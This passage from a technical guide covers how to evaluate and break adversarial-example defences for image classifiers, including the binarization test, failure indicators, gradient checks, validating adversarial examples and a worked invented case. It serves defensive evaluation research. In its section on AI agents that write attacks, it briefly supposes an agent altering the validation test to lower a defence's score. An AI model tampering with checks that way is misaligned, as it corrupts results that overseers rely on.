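3. Run all 1,001 images through the defence as far as the last layer and record their features.
4. Train a linear classifier to separate the two classes by their features. If it can't do so without error, skip this test image.
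5. Move the dividing line between the classes almost all the way to the planted example, and rescale the scores to the range of the original network's scores.
6. Run the original attack on the new classifier, with the same code, loss, steps and bound.
7. As a control, try about as many random perturbations as the attack tried.

The test score is the share of images for which the attack finds any input in the boundary class, planted or not.

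The simplest case is a network whose features are the pixel values. The weights of the new layer would be roughly equal in size, each with the sign of the planted change to its pixel value. PGD would follow these signs straight to the planted example. A random choice of 3,072 signs would typically get about 2% of the way there, so random search would almost certainly fail. An attack that moved only 60% of the pixel values in the right direction would get 20% of the way and fail, although it might well succeed with a bound of 255/255.

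### Eleven failures out of thirteen

Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95 and tested the original evaluations of 13 published defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images. Eleven evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

One of the two was a training method by Sarkar and colleagues, whose original evaluation scored 0.04, meaning the attack missed 96% of the adversarial examples that were certain to exist. It missed them because the evaluation code let the stored averages that the network's batch normalization layers use to rescale internal signals change during the attack. Freezing these averages and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 brought the score to 1.0. The repaired attack cut the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

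The other was a detector, which rejects inputs that look adversarial. For detectors the test has two versions. In the regular version, the detector accepts the planted example, so the attack must change the label without triggering the detector. In the inverted version, the attack must change the label and trigger the detector. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck but should not pass both. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

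The unit test also works on later defences. When Zhang and colleagues ran it on the original evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere, the attack scored 60%, missing four in ten of the guaranteed adversarial examples. This was a strong reason to distrust the published accuracy before anyone had built a better attack. However, the score measures success on an artificial two-class problem and cannot be converted into robust accuracy, so it does not show how far accuracy will fall.

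### How an attack can pass wrongly

Two of the 13 evaluations passed although they were flawed. In one, the attack tried to steer the prediction away from the label the classifier had originally predicted instead of the correct label, so if the classifier was already wrong about an image, the attack sometimes corrected it. The binarization test can't expose this mistake because the new two-class classifier is always right about the unaltered image.

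The other was the evaluation of feature scattering, one of the defences with imbalanced gradients. The random control succeeded on more than 75% of images, even with 9,999 inner copies per image, so the test was too easy to reveal much about the attack. Adversarial interpolation training also has imbalanced gradients, and its original evaluation did fail the test. But a two-class layer may remove the imbalance, since raising one score is often the same as lowering the other. A pass is therefore poor evidence that the original model's gradients are balanced.

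The test can also be too hard. If the dividing line is very close to the planted example, even a good attack may narrowly miss it. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest setting and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. If no setting achieves this, the attack fails the test. If one does, the attack should also succeed far more often than the random control. Because this procedure lets evaluators choose a setting that suits their attack, they should report the control's success rate next to the score.

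Zimmermann and colleagues compared three attacks on one defence. The original PGD attack left 32.32% robust accuracy, Auto-PGD left 8.16% and FAB left 0.71%. As the test got harder, the two PGD attacks' test scores fell while FAB's stayed at 1.0, so the harder settings separated the best attack from the other two.

Four of the improved attacks that broke defences also failed the test. Their adversarial examples are still valid, because anyone can check them on the original model. The failures suggest that a stronger attack could lower the defences' accuracy further.

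### Six indicators of attack failure

A low binarization score shows that something is wrong but not what. The six indicators of Pintor and colleagues each look for one known fault and come with a repair:

| Indicator | Trigger | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero everywhere, or computing it gives an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more very close to the image | EOT |
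| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned another image | Return the best image |
| Incomplete optimisation | At least 1% of the improvement in loss came in the last ten steps | More steps or another step size |
| Transfer failure | The adversarial example fools a substitute model but not the defence | Attack every part of the defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no bound | Another loss |

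The second indicator compares the loss L₀ at the image with the losses L₁ to L₁₀₀ at random points within about 0.001 of it:

V = average of |L₀ − Lᵢ| / L₀, capped at 1

If L₀ is 0.50 and three neighbours have losses of 0.52, 0.47 and 0.51, the relative changes are 4%, 6% and 2%. V is 4%, which is below the trigger. The formula divides by L₀, so it can give a false alarm when the model is very confident and the loss is close to zero.

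Pintor and colleagues check the first two indicators on ten images before running the attack, because a useless gradient would waste the computing time of a full run. After the attack, they check for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure, fix any problems they find, and repeat the attack on the affected images. If the attack still fails and no indicator shows a problem, they remove the bound.

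They tested this procedure on seven defences, with 100 images each:

| Defence | Alarms in the original evaluation | Original accuracy | After repairs | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Gradients, unconstrained | 95% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all | Unstable, silent, incomplete, unconstrained | 67% | 9% | 35% | 28% |
| Random input transformations | Unstable, silent, incomplete | 32% | 0% | 12% | 12% |
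| Ensemble diversity | Incomplete, unconstrained | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a weakness into a strength | Incomplete, unconstrained | 77% | 1% | 3% | 68% |
| JPEG compression | Gradients, transfer | 74% | 1% | 51% | 70% |
| Deep neural rejection | Incomplete, unconstrained | 75% | 3% | 2% | 20% |

Each repair addresses the problem that the indicators detected. Defensive distillation trains a network to be so confident that the softmax gradient disappears, so the repaired attack works on the logits instead. The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest signals in each layer, so small changes to the image can make the loss jump. The repaired attack therefore averages the loss over 2,000 noisy copies of the image. It still triggered two indicators, so the true robust accuracy may be below the measured 9%.

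Neither version of Auto-PGD did well against all seven defences. The DLR loss failed against deep neural rejection because all the class scores were nearly equal, which made its denominator tiny. Two sound evaluations, one of an undefended network and one of an adversarially trained network, triggered no indicators.

These results are encouraging, but Pintor and colleagues chose the seven defences because they already knew the evaluations were wrong. They also set the two numerical thresholds using the same models. However, any threshold for unstable predictions from 10% to 30% would have separated the undefended network, where V averaged 2%, from k-winners-take-all, where it averaged 41%.

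The sixth indicator is the hardest to interpret. Pintor and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD on six robust models with the bound removed, and the attack failed on between two and ten of the ten images tested for each model. They conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. But this indicator is a version of the large-bound check, and an attack that fails with no bound can still work properly at 8/255. Failing this check is a reason to try other attacks at the standard bound, not evidence that the published accuracies are wrong.

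*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that ignoring a component of the defence when computing the gradient, as BPDA often does, works fairly well for blurring and JPEG compression, which alter an image only slightly. It works much less well for cleaning with a diffusion model, which changes the structure of even an image that has not been attacked.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) objects to checklists in general because most of their items give a yes or no, which ignores how severe the masking is. It proposes graded measures instead. The second and fourth indicators are already based on graded numbers, so it makes sense to report those numbers along with the alarms.

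### Attacks that should not succeed where PGD fails

Another way to test PGD is to run a different kind of attack on the images it failed to break. Every success is an adversarial example that PGD missed, so it lowers robust accuracy directly. This test needs no threshold.

An attack used to check PGD has to work differently from it. On one of Mahmood and colleagues' ballot networks, comparing PGD with Auto-PGD and a version of PGD with momentum would not have revealed the problem, because all three relied on the same gradient, which had vanished.

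Square Attack, which uses only the classifier's scores, is a good choice. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, show how much it can reveal. TRADES is a common form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs for clean and perturbed images. They trained CIFAR-100 networks with identical settings and different random seeds, and some came out much weaker than PGD indicated:

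| Attack | Ordinary run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| Square Attack | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| AutoAttack | 20.27% | 10.42% |

The unstable network has higher accuracy than the other under PGD, but only half the other's accuracy under AutoAttack. A designer who trained several networks and kept the one with the highest PGD accuracy could easily pick the worst. Li and colleagues count a run as masked if PGD accuracy exceeds Square Attack accuracy by at least eight percentage points. With these settings, 7 out of 10 runs met this criterion, and doubling the penalty weight reduced that to none. Masking can therefore depend on the random seed, so a check on one trained network does not cover another trained with the same method.

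In the ordinary run, PGD and Square Attack left almost the same accuracy, but AutoAttack found adversarial examples for another four percent of the test images. Comparing PGD with Square Attack can reveal a nearly useless gradient but may miss one that is only poor.

According to Pintor and colleagues, RobustBench makes this comparison automatically and flags an evaluation if Square Attack leaves lower accuracy than the gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack. They warn that the check can't catch every flawed evaluation, because finding adversarial examples without gradients is harder and takes more computation. Square Attack's 5,000 queries take about 17 times as much computation as 100 steps of PGD, if a backward pass through the classifier takes twice as long as a forward pass.

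*Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) reports black-box attacks that beat AutoAttack on two older defences, CAAA and SODEF, and concludes that both mask their gradients. For CAAA the attack was Square Attack, which AutoAttack already includes, so the difference must come from the settings, from chance or from how the defence responds to repeated queries. It would be worth finding out which before concluding that CAAA masks its gradients.

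Testing transfer from another model takes less computation. The best source model is usually the defence itself with the suspect component removed. Replacing CrossMax with a mean exposed Ensemble Everything Everywhere in this way. Adversarial examples from an unrelated model may not fool the defence at all, and a white-box attack that does better than they do may still be weak. *Fluently Lying* (2026) has this problem. Transferred attacks had no effect on its object detector, EMS-YOLO, while white-box attacks had a large one, and the paper calls this inconsistent with obfuscated gradients. The result does show that the gradient is useful to some degree, but outperforming an attack that has no effect is little evidence that the white-box attack is strong. The paper leaves query-based attacks and the full AutoAttack for later work.

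The lowest standard for an attack is to do better than random sampling. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

### Comparing the gradient with finite differences

PGD may also fail because the code computes the wrong gradient. An evaluator can check this by changing the image slightly and seeing whether the loss changes as the gradient predicts. For a direction v of length 1 and a small step h, the measured slope is

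D = [ L(x + hv) − L(x − hv) ] / 2h

and it should equal the dot product of v and the gradient. The step must be neither too large nor too small. *GradRepair-ODE* (2026), which uses the same formula to check gradients during training, gives an error that grows as h² plus u/h, where u is the size of the computer's rounding errors. If h is too large, the loss curves between the two points. If it is too small, rounding dominates. With ordinary 32-bit numbers and a loss near 1, u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a step of 10⁻⁶ can put the slope wrong by 0.06. The usual remedy is to try several step sizes and look for a range in which D stays the same. A randomised defence must make the same random choices at both points.

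Diffusion-based cleaning shows why this check is worthwhile. The defence DiffPure runs dozens of cleaning steps, and computing the exact gradient through all of them takes a lot of memory, so its designers used an approximate gradient. *ADBM* (2024) cites later work that found this approximation flawed, and adds that some of the improved attacks still used too few iterations or too few random draws.

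The choice of direction matters a lot. In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) applied the check to a defence that puts small filters in front of a frozen ImageNet classifier and trains them to have different gradients. They used ten random directions per image and three step sizes. The median difference between the predicted and measured slopes was 0.005 to 0.008, which they took as evidence that the gradients are informative.

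That difference is not small for this model. The median length of the gradient was 1.67, and an image of the usual size, 224 by 224 pixels, has 150,528 colour values. A random direction is almost at right angles to any given gradient, so the slope along it is typically 1.67/√150,528, or about 0.004. The error was at least as large as the slope being measured, so a gradient of zero might have done equally well.

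It is better to measure the slope along the gradient that the attack uses, where it should be close to that gradient's length, 1.67 in this case. Random directions are still useful for estimating the length of the true gradient. The square of that length is about n times the average of D², where D is the slope along a random unit direction and n is the number of pixel values. If D² averages 0.0003 on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, the true gradient has a length of about √(3,072 × 0.0003) = 0.96. If the slope along the attack's direction is only 0.24, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients is 0.25, and the attack is using a poor approximation of the true gradient.

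A correct gradient can still be useless for an attack. The function x + 0.01 sin(1000x), the earlier example of a front end that barely changes its input, illustrates this at two points:

| x | Exact slope | Measured with h = 0.0001 | Measured with h = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 10.98 | 0.46 |
| 0.00314 | −9 | −8.98 | 1.54 |

The small step confirms that the code is right. The larger step, a little over 2/255, is about as far as PGD moves per step, and over that distance the exact slope has the wrong size at one point and the wrong sign at the other. It therefore helps to run the check twice, with a tiny step to test the code and with the attack's own step to test whether the gradient is useful. With BPDA, only the larger step is informative, because BPDA deliberately replaces the true gradient, so the two slopes will often differ at a tiny step.

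### Plotting a slice of the loss surface

A plot of the loss can show why a gradient misleads PGD. The evaluator chooses two directions, d₁ and d₂, and computes the loss at x + a·d₁ + b·d₂ for a grid of values of a and b. Spikes suggest that the attack needs averaging, and a flat area suggests a different loss. PGD can get stuck at an isolated peak before it reaches an adversarial example.

For Ensemble Everything Everywhere, Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss along two directions, one towards a known adversarial example and one random. They made one plot with the defence's randomness on, one with it fixed, and one averaged over many random draws. The averaged plot had a smoother overall shape but kept small spikes. Comparing the three plots separated the effect of the randomness from that of the network.

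Li and colleagues plotted a surface using the sign of the gradient as one direction and random signs as the other. The surface was much more jagged for the unstable TRADES network than for the ordinary one. This agrees with the Square Attack result, though a plot for one image is only an illustration.

Guesmi and Shafique plotted two random directions, going 3/255 each way on a 41 by 41 grid, and found a smooth, nearly flat surface. But they describe the directions as orthonormal, so each has length 1, and moving 3/255 along one changes a typical colour value by only about 0.01/255. Their attacks could change every value by 4/255. Almost any differentiable network looks smooth over so short a distance. PGD with EOT left the defence with 48% to 57% accuracy on four classifiers, so it may still be robust, but this plot adds almost nothing to that evidence.

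To be informative, a plot of the loss surface should extend to the full bound and include a direction that an attack would follow. Even then, it shows only two dimensions out of thousands, so a smooth plot does not rule out problems elsewhere. Imbalanced gradients can also mislead PGD on a surface with no spikes.

### How much loss is still within reach

Li and colleagues also measure how far PGD is from a local maximum, using a quantity called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). It is the largest further rise in loss that the gradient predicts within the bound. For an attack that has reached the image xₖ, with gradient g there,

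FOSC = ε × (sum of the absolute values of g) − (xₖ − x) · g

Suppose an attack with a bound of 8 steps has changed two pixel values by +8 and +3, and their gradients are +0.5 and −0.2. The formula gives 8 × 0.7 − (4 − 0.6) = 2.2. The first value is already at the bound in the direction of its gradient, so it adds nothing. The second could still move 11 steps down, from +3 to −8, at 0.2 per step, which accounts for the 2.2.

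In the unstable TRADES runs, FOSC rose sharply while PGD accuracy hardly changed, so the problem was visible in FOSC but not in the accuracy. Computing FOSC takes only one gradient per image. But FOSC is also zero when the gradient is zero, so on an overconfident network the attack looks as if it has converged perfectly.

Talluri combines a measure of this name with other signals in an automatic detector and reports that the detector flagged 11 of 12 set-ups with known masking (92%). Without the comparison between white-box and black-box attacks, the rate fell to 83%. This is weak evidence, because Talluri chose the threshold for the measure using the same 12 set-ups. The measure is also questionable, because it is the average length of the gradient and flags masking above 0.1, so it would not flag a gradient of exactly zero.

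### Which tests to run first

The tests that need the least compute use only a few images and find faults that would spoil every later result. The table lists the number of passes through the network each test needs per image, excluding the attack itself.

| Test | Extra work per image | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or missing gradient | 1 gradient | Overconfidence, rounding, components with no gradient | A gradient that is wrong but not zero |
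| Silent success, incomplete optimisation | None if the attack saves its path | Coding errors, too few steps | A misleading plateau |
| Finite differences | 2 passes per direction | Wrong gradient code, a rough loss | A smooth loss that leads to a dead end |
| Unstable predictions | 101 passes | Randomness, a rough loss | The same |
| Transfer | 1 pass, plus an attack on the other model | A component that hides the gradient | Faults that the other model shares |
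| Loss-surface plot | 1,681 passes for a 41-by-41 grid | Spikes, flat areas, traps | Anything outside the slice |
| Binarization test | About 1,000 passes, plus another full attack | An attack too weak for the network's features | Faults in the output layer or the labels |
| Square Attack | Up to 5,000 passes | Severe gradient masking | A mediocre gradient |

Random sampling can use any number of passes, and the binarization test already includes random sampling as its control. Transfer and Square Attack need to run only on the images on which PGD fails. The binarization test is best run after the attack has passed the tests that need less compute, because any later change to the attack means repeating the binarization test.

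## Deciding whether a defence is broken

A defence is broken when an attack produces valid adversarial examples, within the bound the defence claims, that reduce the complete defence's accuracy to well below the claimed figure. A weakness in an attack makes the robustness score it produced unreliable, but doesn't show that the defence fails.

A defence's robustness claim applies only within its perturbation bound. Carlini and colleagues say that attackers should always keep to the defence's stated threat model. They consider it useful research to show that a defence fails under a different threat model, but say this "is not a break of the defense". Success at 64/255 therefore doesn't refute a claim of robustness at 8/255.

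Testing the complete defence matters because images that fool a classifier without its filter or detector may not fool the whole system. The attacker may know everything about that system except a secret that the defender can easily replace and that nobody can extract by querying the model. Random numbers drawn afresh for each prediction qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can work it out by comparing the outputs with the expected ones.

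There is no agreed threshold for "well below". *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for AI agents that attack defences, counts an attack as successful if it cuts accuracy to less than half of clean accuracy. This rule is convenient for counting successful attacks but a poor guide to a single defence. Under AutoAttack, the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues stays above the threshold by half a percentage point. A defence that has 90% clean accuracy, claims 70% under attack and falls to 50% also stays above it, although its claim is wrong by 20 points. It is better to compare the new accuracy with the claim, allowing for sampling error, and then with the accuracy of the same model without the defence.

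### Complete breaks, partial benefits and open cases

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-evaluated thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences. Its attacks lowered the accuracy of every one, but the outcomes differed a lot.

The k-winners-take-all network was completely broken. Its designers claimed 50.0% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained version. An attack that averaged the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of the image at each step reduced that accuracy to 0.16%.

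ME-Net, which discards random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it, kept some of its benefit under attack. BPDA alone reduced its accuracy to 35%, and also averaging the gradient over 40 random draws reduced it to 15%. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked the classifier without the reconstruction step and could not get the classifier's accuracy below 10%, apparently because training on reconstructed images had made it slightly robust. However, adding ME-Net to adversarial training lowered accuracy under attack from over 40% to 32% with the same architecture.

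Mixup Inference, which blends each image with several others and averages the predictions, lost most of its claimed improvement under a stronger attack but stayed about as robust as the adversarially trained model it was built on. Its designers reported about 57% accuracy under their own adaptive attack, compared with 42.5% for the underlying model. Their attack averaged the finished perturbations from several failed attacks. Tramèr and colleagues instead ran PGD through the blending step, which reduced accuracy to 43.9%. They used only 50 steps and no restarts, so a more thorough attack could easily remove the remaining 1.4-point advantage.

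Some evaluations don't show whether a defence is broken. SABRE's impossible accuracy at ε = 0.5 showed that its evaluation was unreliable, but it took a repaired attack at the claimed bound to show that the defence was broken. A result can also be inconclusive because there are too few test inputs. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests defences that clean up images of web-shop pages for AI agents, first against an attacker who doesn't know the defence and then against one who does. When the defence was JPEG compression, the second attacker cut accuracy from 40.0% to 8.3% on 60 pages, a clear result. With a diffusion-based defence called SSNI, accuracy fell from 45% to 30% on 20 pages, a net loss of only three pages. Even if no page changed in the other direction, three losses out of three would happen by chance one time in eight.

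### Checking the adversarial examples

A claimed break needs checking too, and this is easier than checking a claimed defence because the evidence is a set of images. The attack should save its final images without lossy compression, together with the index of each original. A separate script that shares no code with the attack then does the following:

1. Load the originals from the dataset, not from copies that the attack saved.
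2. Compute the largest change to any colour value, max |x′ − x|, for each image and compare it with ε. A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ allows for the rounding of 32-bit numbers.
3. Check that every value is a number between 0 and 1. A test for "distance greater than ε" can miss invalid values, because comparing anything with "not a number" gives false.
4. If the attacker has to supply an image file, round every value to a multiple of 1/255 and measure the distance again.
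5. Run the complete defence on the resulting images, using the designers' own prediction code. Run it on the originals as well, to confirm that it reproduces the published clean accuracy.
6. If the defence uses randomness, classify each image many times with fresh draws and report the average accuracy.

Rounding pixel values to whole steps of 1/255 can push an image outside the bound. Some defences use ε = 0.031, which is about 7.9/255. A change of 7.9 steps would normally round to 8, so the script must round it towards the original, to 7. With ε = 8/255 exactly, ordinary rounding keeps the image within the bound. In either case, rounding can cause a barely misclassified image to be classified correctly again, and that image then counts as surviving the attack.

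The last step guards against successes that come from luck. One of the thirteen defences, a classifier built on a generative model, misclassified an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues cut its MNIST accuracy below 50% by trying a few thousand random perturbations, then traced this result to the model's own variability.

### How one attack exceeded its bound

*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024) was the first version of a paper on Ensemble Everything Everywhere. It reported that an attack at 8/255 left 4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, but both figures were too low because the attack had exceeded its bound.

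The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, each starting from the images that the previous round had produced. Within a round, PGD correctly kept every pixel value within 8/255 of the image it had received. From the second round on, that image was already perturbed, so the allowed range moved with it. For a pixel value of 100 on the 0–255 scale, this could happen:

| Round | Centre of the allowed range | Allowed range | Value after the round | Change from the original |
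|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 92 to 108 | 108 | 8 |
| 2 | 108 | 100 to 116 | 116 | 16 |
| 3 | 116 | 108 to 124 | 124 | 24 |

Fort discovered the error when he tried to reproduce the attack with his own code, which tracked the size of the perturbation. When he ran the original code, he measured changes of 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. The allowed change reached 128/255 by round 16, which is enough to turn any image uniform grey, and 160/255 by round 20. Zhang confirmed the error in December 2024.

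If an attack runs in several rounds and each round measures the perturbation from its own starting image, the final image can exceed the perturbation bound. A distance check inside each round misses this error because it measures from the same wrong image. A separate script that measures from the original test images catches it. The fix is to give each round both the image to start from and the original to measure from.

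The corrected attack left about 11% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, so the defence was still broken. The correction didn't affect the early stages of the attack, which had already cut CIFAR-10 accuracy to less than half of what AutoAttack measured. But the difference between 1% and 14% matters when judging whether the idea has any value, and the first version had suggested that it had almost none.

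### Choosing a baseline

An accuracy under attack means little without something to compare it with. As of April 2026, RobustBench lists these results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best model on the list | 93.68% | 73.71% |

If a new defence has 55% robust accuracy, 59 models on the list do better, even though the result is impressive compared with an undefended network. Comparing it with the best model could be unfair, because that model is a very large network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. The best ResNet-18-sized network on the list has 58.50%. On CIFAR-100, the top RobustBench score is 42.66%, about three times the corrected figure for Ensemble Everything Everywhere.

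The most informative baseline is the same network without the new component. RobustBench allows this comparison for four models that add a component to an existing robust network. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal signals, and SODEF adds a block based on differential equations.

| Addition and dataset | Network alone | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known attack |
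|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the top network, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on another network, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| SODEF, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Under AutoAttack, the added component appears to help by 1 to 5 points in all four cases, but better attacks remove the whole gain each time. The better attack against MeanSparse on CIFAR-10 was Auto-PGD with BPDA, and against SODEF it was AutoAttack plus adversarial examples made for the network alone. These models are still among the most robust known, but the claim that the added component makes them more robust does not hold.

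### Why adaptive attacks remain necessary

The ranking's maintainers expected such problems. In *RobustBench*, the paper that describes the ranking, they invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, so that designers don't fit new defences to AutoAttack. Tramèr and colleagues explain that, for any fixed attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. AutoAttack's designers had tested it on four of the thirteen defences in the 2020 study, and it only partly broke two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely.

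An attack labelled "adaptive" may still be too weak to show that a defence works. Almost no defence papers tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Yet "On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (2020) broke all thirteen defences it examined, mostly with well-known techniques. Many designers had reused an attack built for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

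Breaking ensemble diversity, which trains several networks to make different mistakes, took little more than a larger step size and a longer attack. Its designers reported 48.4% accuracy at ε = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, using attacks with ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26%, using 50 steps cut it to 20%, and using 250 steps cut it to 10%. Running the attack three times per image reduced accuracy to 7%. The remaining images were misclassified under an attack that starts from a distant misclassified image and moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original.

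Attacking asymmetrical adversarial training effectively required a different loss. This defence trains one detector for each class and, in one version, rejects an image if the predicted class's detector gives it a low score. The designers' attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors, although it only had to fool one, and so wasted much of its perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one class at a time and reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%. For a second version, which classifies with the detectors alone, they reduced it from 55% to 37%. Doubling the steps to 200 and using ten restarts lowered robust accuracy by only about one more point, so they considered further large drops unlikely.

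An adaptive attack should do better than one that ignores the defence. If it does hardly better, it probably isn't using its knowledge of the defence well. Tramèr and colleagues noticed this small improvement in the Mixup Inference results before they had built a better attack.

### AI agents that write attacks

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no automated tool could evaluate every defence thoroughly, because each defence needs its own attack. This objection is sound for tools that run a fixed set of attacks, but weaker for AI agents, which can read a defence's code and write an attack for it.

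*AutoAdvExBench* tests how well AI agents can break 75 implementations of image defences, 51 from research projects and 24 simplified versions from a course. An agent receives the code, a perturbation bound and 1,000 images, and must return 1,000 perturbed images. In the final version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that a combination of agents broke 87% of the course implementations and 37% of the research ones. Claude Opus 4, the best single model they name, broke 79% and 30% respectively.

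An earlier version of the paper shows where an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got stuck on the 51 research implementations:

| Stage | Implementations that reached it |
|---|---|
| Defence runs and gives predictions | 31 |
| Usable gradient | 22 |
| Successful one-step attack | 13 |
| Successful PGD attack | 11 |

The largest number of failures came before any attack began, when the agent couldn't get 20 of the defences to run in the required form. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. When PGD ran but the gradient was misleading, the agent never found the right fix. Carlini and colleagues warn that a success on the benchmark isn't a definitive break, since they may have simplified a defence or chosen poor settings for it.

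These scores come from 2024 and 2025 models. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now. In *Claudini* (2026), agents designed new language-model attacks that beat more than 30 existing methods, and the paper proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum standard for evaluating defences.

An AI agent is worth running as one more attacker against an image defence. If the agent succeeds, a separate script can check its images in the same way as those from any other attack. The agent should not have access to that script, because it could also lower the defence's score by changing the test. If the agent fails, that is weak evidence that the defence is robust, particularly if the agent never got the code to run.

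### An invented evaluation, from claim to verdict

In this invented example, a defence puts a small learned filter in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. Its designers claim 68% robust accuracy at a perturbation bound of 8/255, compared with 50% for the classifier alone. They used PGD with 20 steps of size 2/255 and one start. The evaluator uses 1,000 test images and computes accuracy over all of them. Clean accuracy is 86.0%.

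The published attack leaves 68.2%. Increasing the number of steps to 200 leaves 66.1%, and 400 steps leave 66.0%, a difference of one image, so the attack has converged. Ten starts of 200 steps leave 65.0%. The evaluator then runs this attack at other bounds with steps of ε/4, next to a noise-only control:

| Bound | PGD | Noise only |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 76.9% | 85.9% |
| 8/255 | 65.0% | 85.6% |
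| 16/255 | 43.2% | 84.1% |
| 64/255 | 2.7% | 52.0% |
| 128/255 | 0% | 11.0% |
| 255/255 | 0% | 9.6% |

Robust accuracy falls steadily to zero, and PGD lowers it much more than noise does. An evaluator who ran only these checks would accept a robust accuracy close to the one claimed.

Next, the evaluator attacks the classifier alone and feeds the resulting images to the complete defence. These images reduce its accuracy to 58.8%, lower than PGD did with full access to the filter. The filter's gradient must therefore be misleading the attack. Since the filter barely changes an image, the evaluator switches to BPDA.

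| Attack at 8/255 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD through the filter, 10 starts | 65.0% |
| Images made for the classifier alone, 10 starts | 58.8% |
| BPDA, 10 starts | 48.9% |
| BPDA with margin loss, aimed at each of the nine wrong classes | 47.0% |
| Worst result for each image | 46.1% |
| After validation | 46.5% |

The attacks here use 200 steps each and together break 539 of the 1,000 images. The validation script shows that all 539 are within 8/255 of their originals, but four are classified correctly again after rounding to whole pixel values. That leaves 465 surviving images, or 46.5%, with a 95% interval from 43.4% to 49.6%. The claimed 68% is far above this interval.

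Without the filter, the classifier correctly classifies 495 of the same images under equally strong attacks. With the filter, it misclassifies 70 of these but correctly classifies 40 others. This 3.0-point drop in accuracy is 2.9 standard errors, so the filter probably makes the classifier slightly worse.

The claim is broken, and the filter adds no robustness. The model is still fairly robust because of its adversarial training. If the best attack had left accuracy at 60%, the claim would still have been eight points too high, but the filter would have added about ten points.

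### From results to a verdict

The table assumes that the separate script has already validated any successful examples.

| Result | Verdict | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the claimed bound falls to about that of an undefended network | Complete break | Publish the examples and the attack |
| Accuracy falls well below the claim, to that of the same model without the component | Claim broken, no added benefit | Compare both models image by image |
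| Accuracy falls below the claim but stays clearly above that baseline | Claim broken, smaller benefit so far | Report the new figure and keep improving the attack |
| The attack succeeds only above the claimed bound | No break | Retune the attack at the claimed bound |
| Examples fool only a version without one of the components | No break | Use them as starting points against the complete defence |
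| The attack leaves more accuracy at a very large bound than any classifier can have | Evaluation settles nothing | Repair the attack and repeat it at the claimed bound |
| A black-box or transferred attack beats PGD | PGD score is too high, and the defence may be broken | Replace the gradient of the component that misleads PGD |
| The drop is within sampling error | Evaluation settles nothing | Test more images |
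| Varied adaptive attacks converge near the claim, and they pass the binarization test | Claim stands for now | Release the model for others to attack |

Carlini and colleagues recommended in 2019 that anyone who invents an attack should first try it on a defence known to be broken. If the attack fails there too, its failure on a new defence is little evidence that the new defence works.

### What to report

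A reader should be able to repeat the evaluation and see what the evaluator tried. The following items are the minimum:

- **The threat model.** Give the norm, the exact ε, the pixel scale and what the attacker knows. State that ε applies to the original pixels, before any preprocessing.
- **The test set.** Give the number of images, how the evaluator chose them, the clean accuracy and the denominator of any success rate. Include intervals, especially for small samples.
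- **Every attack setting.** List the loss, steps, step size, starts, targets and number of random draws, and explain how the evaluator chose them.
- **The worst result for each image.** Give the combined robust accuracy over all attacks, not only a separate score for each.
- **Results across bounds.** Scionis and colleagues put the reason briefly: "Robustness is a function, not a point." Include the raw runs as well as the combined curve.
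- **The controls.** Show the effect of doubling the iterations, the noise-only result and the large-bound result.
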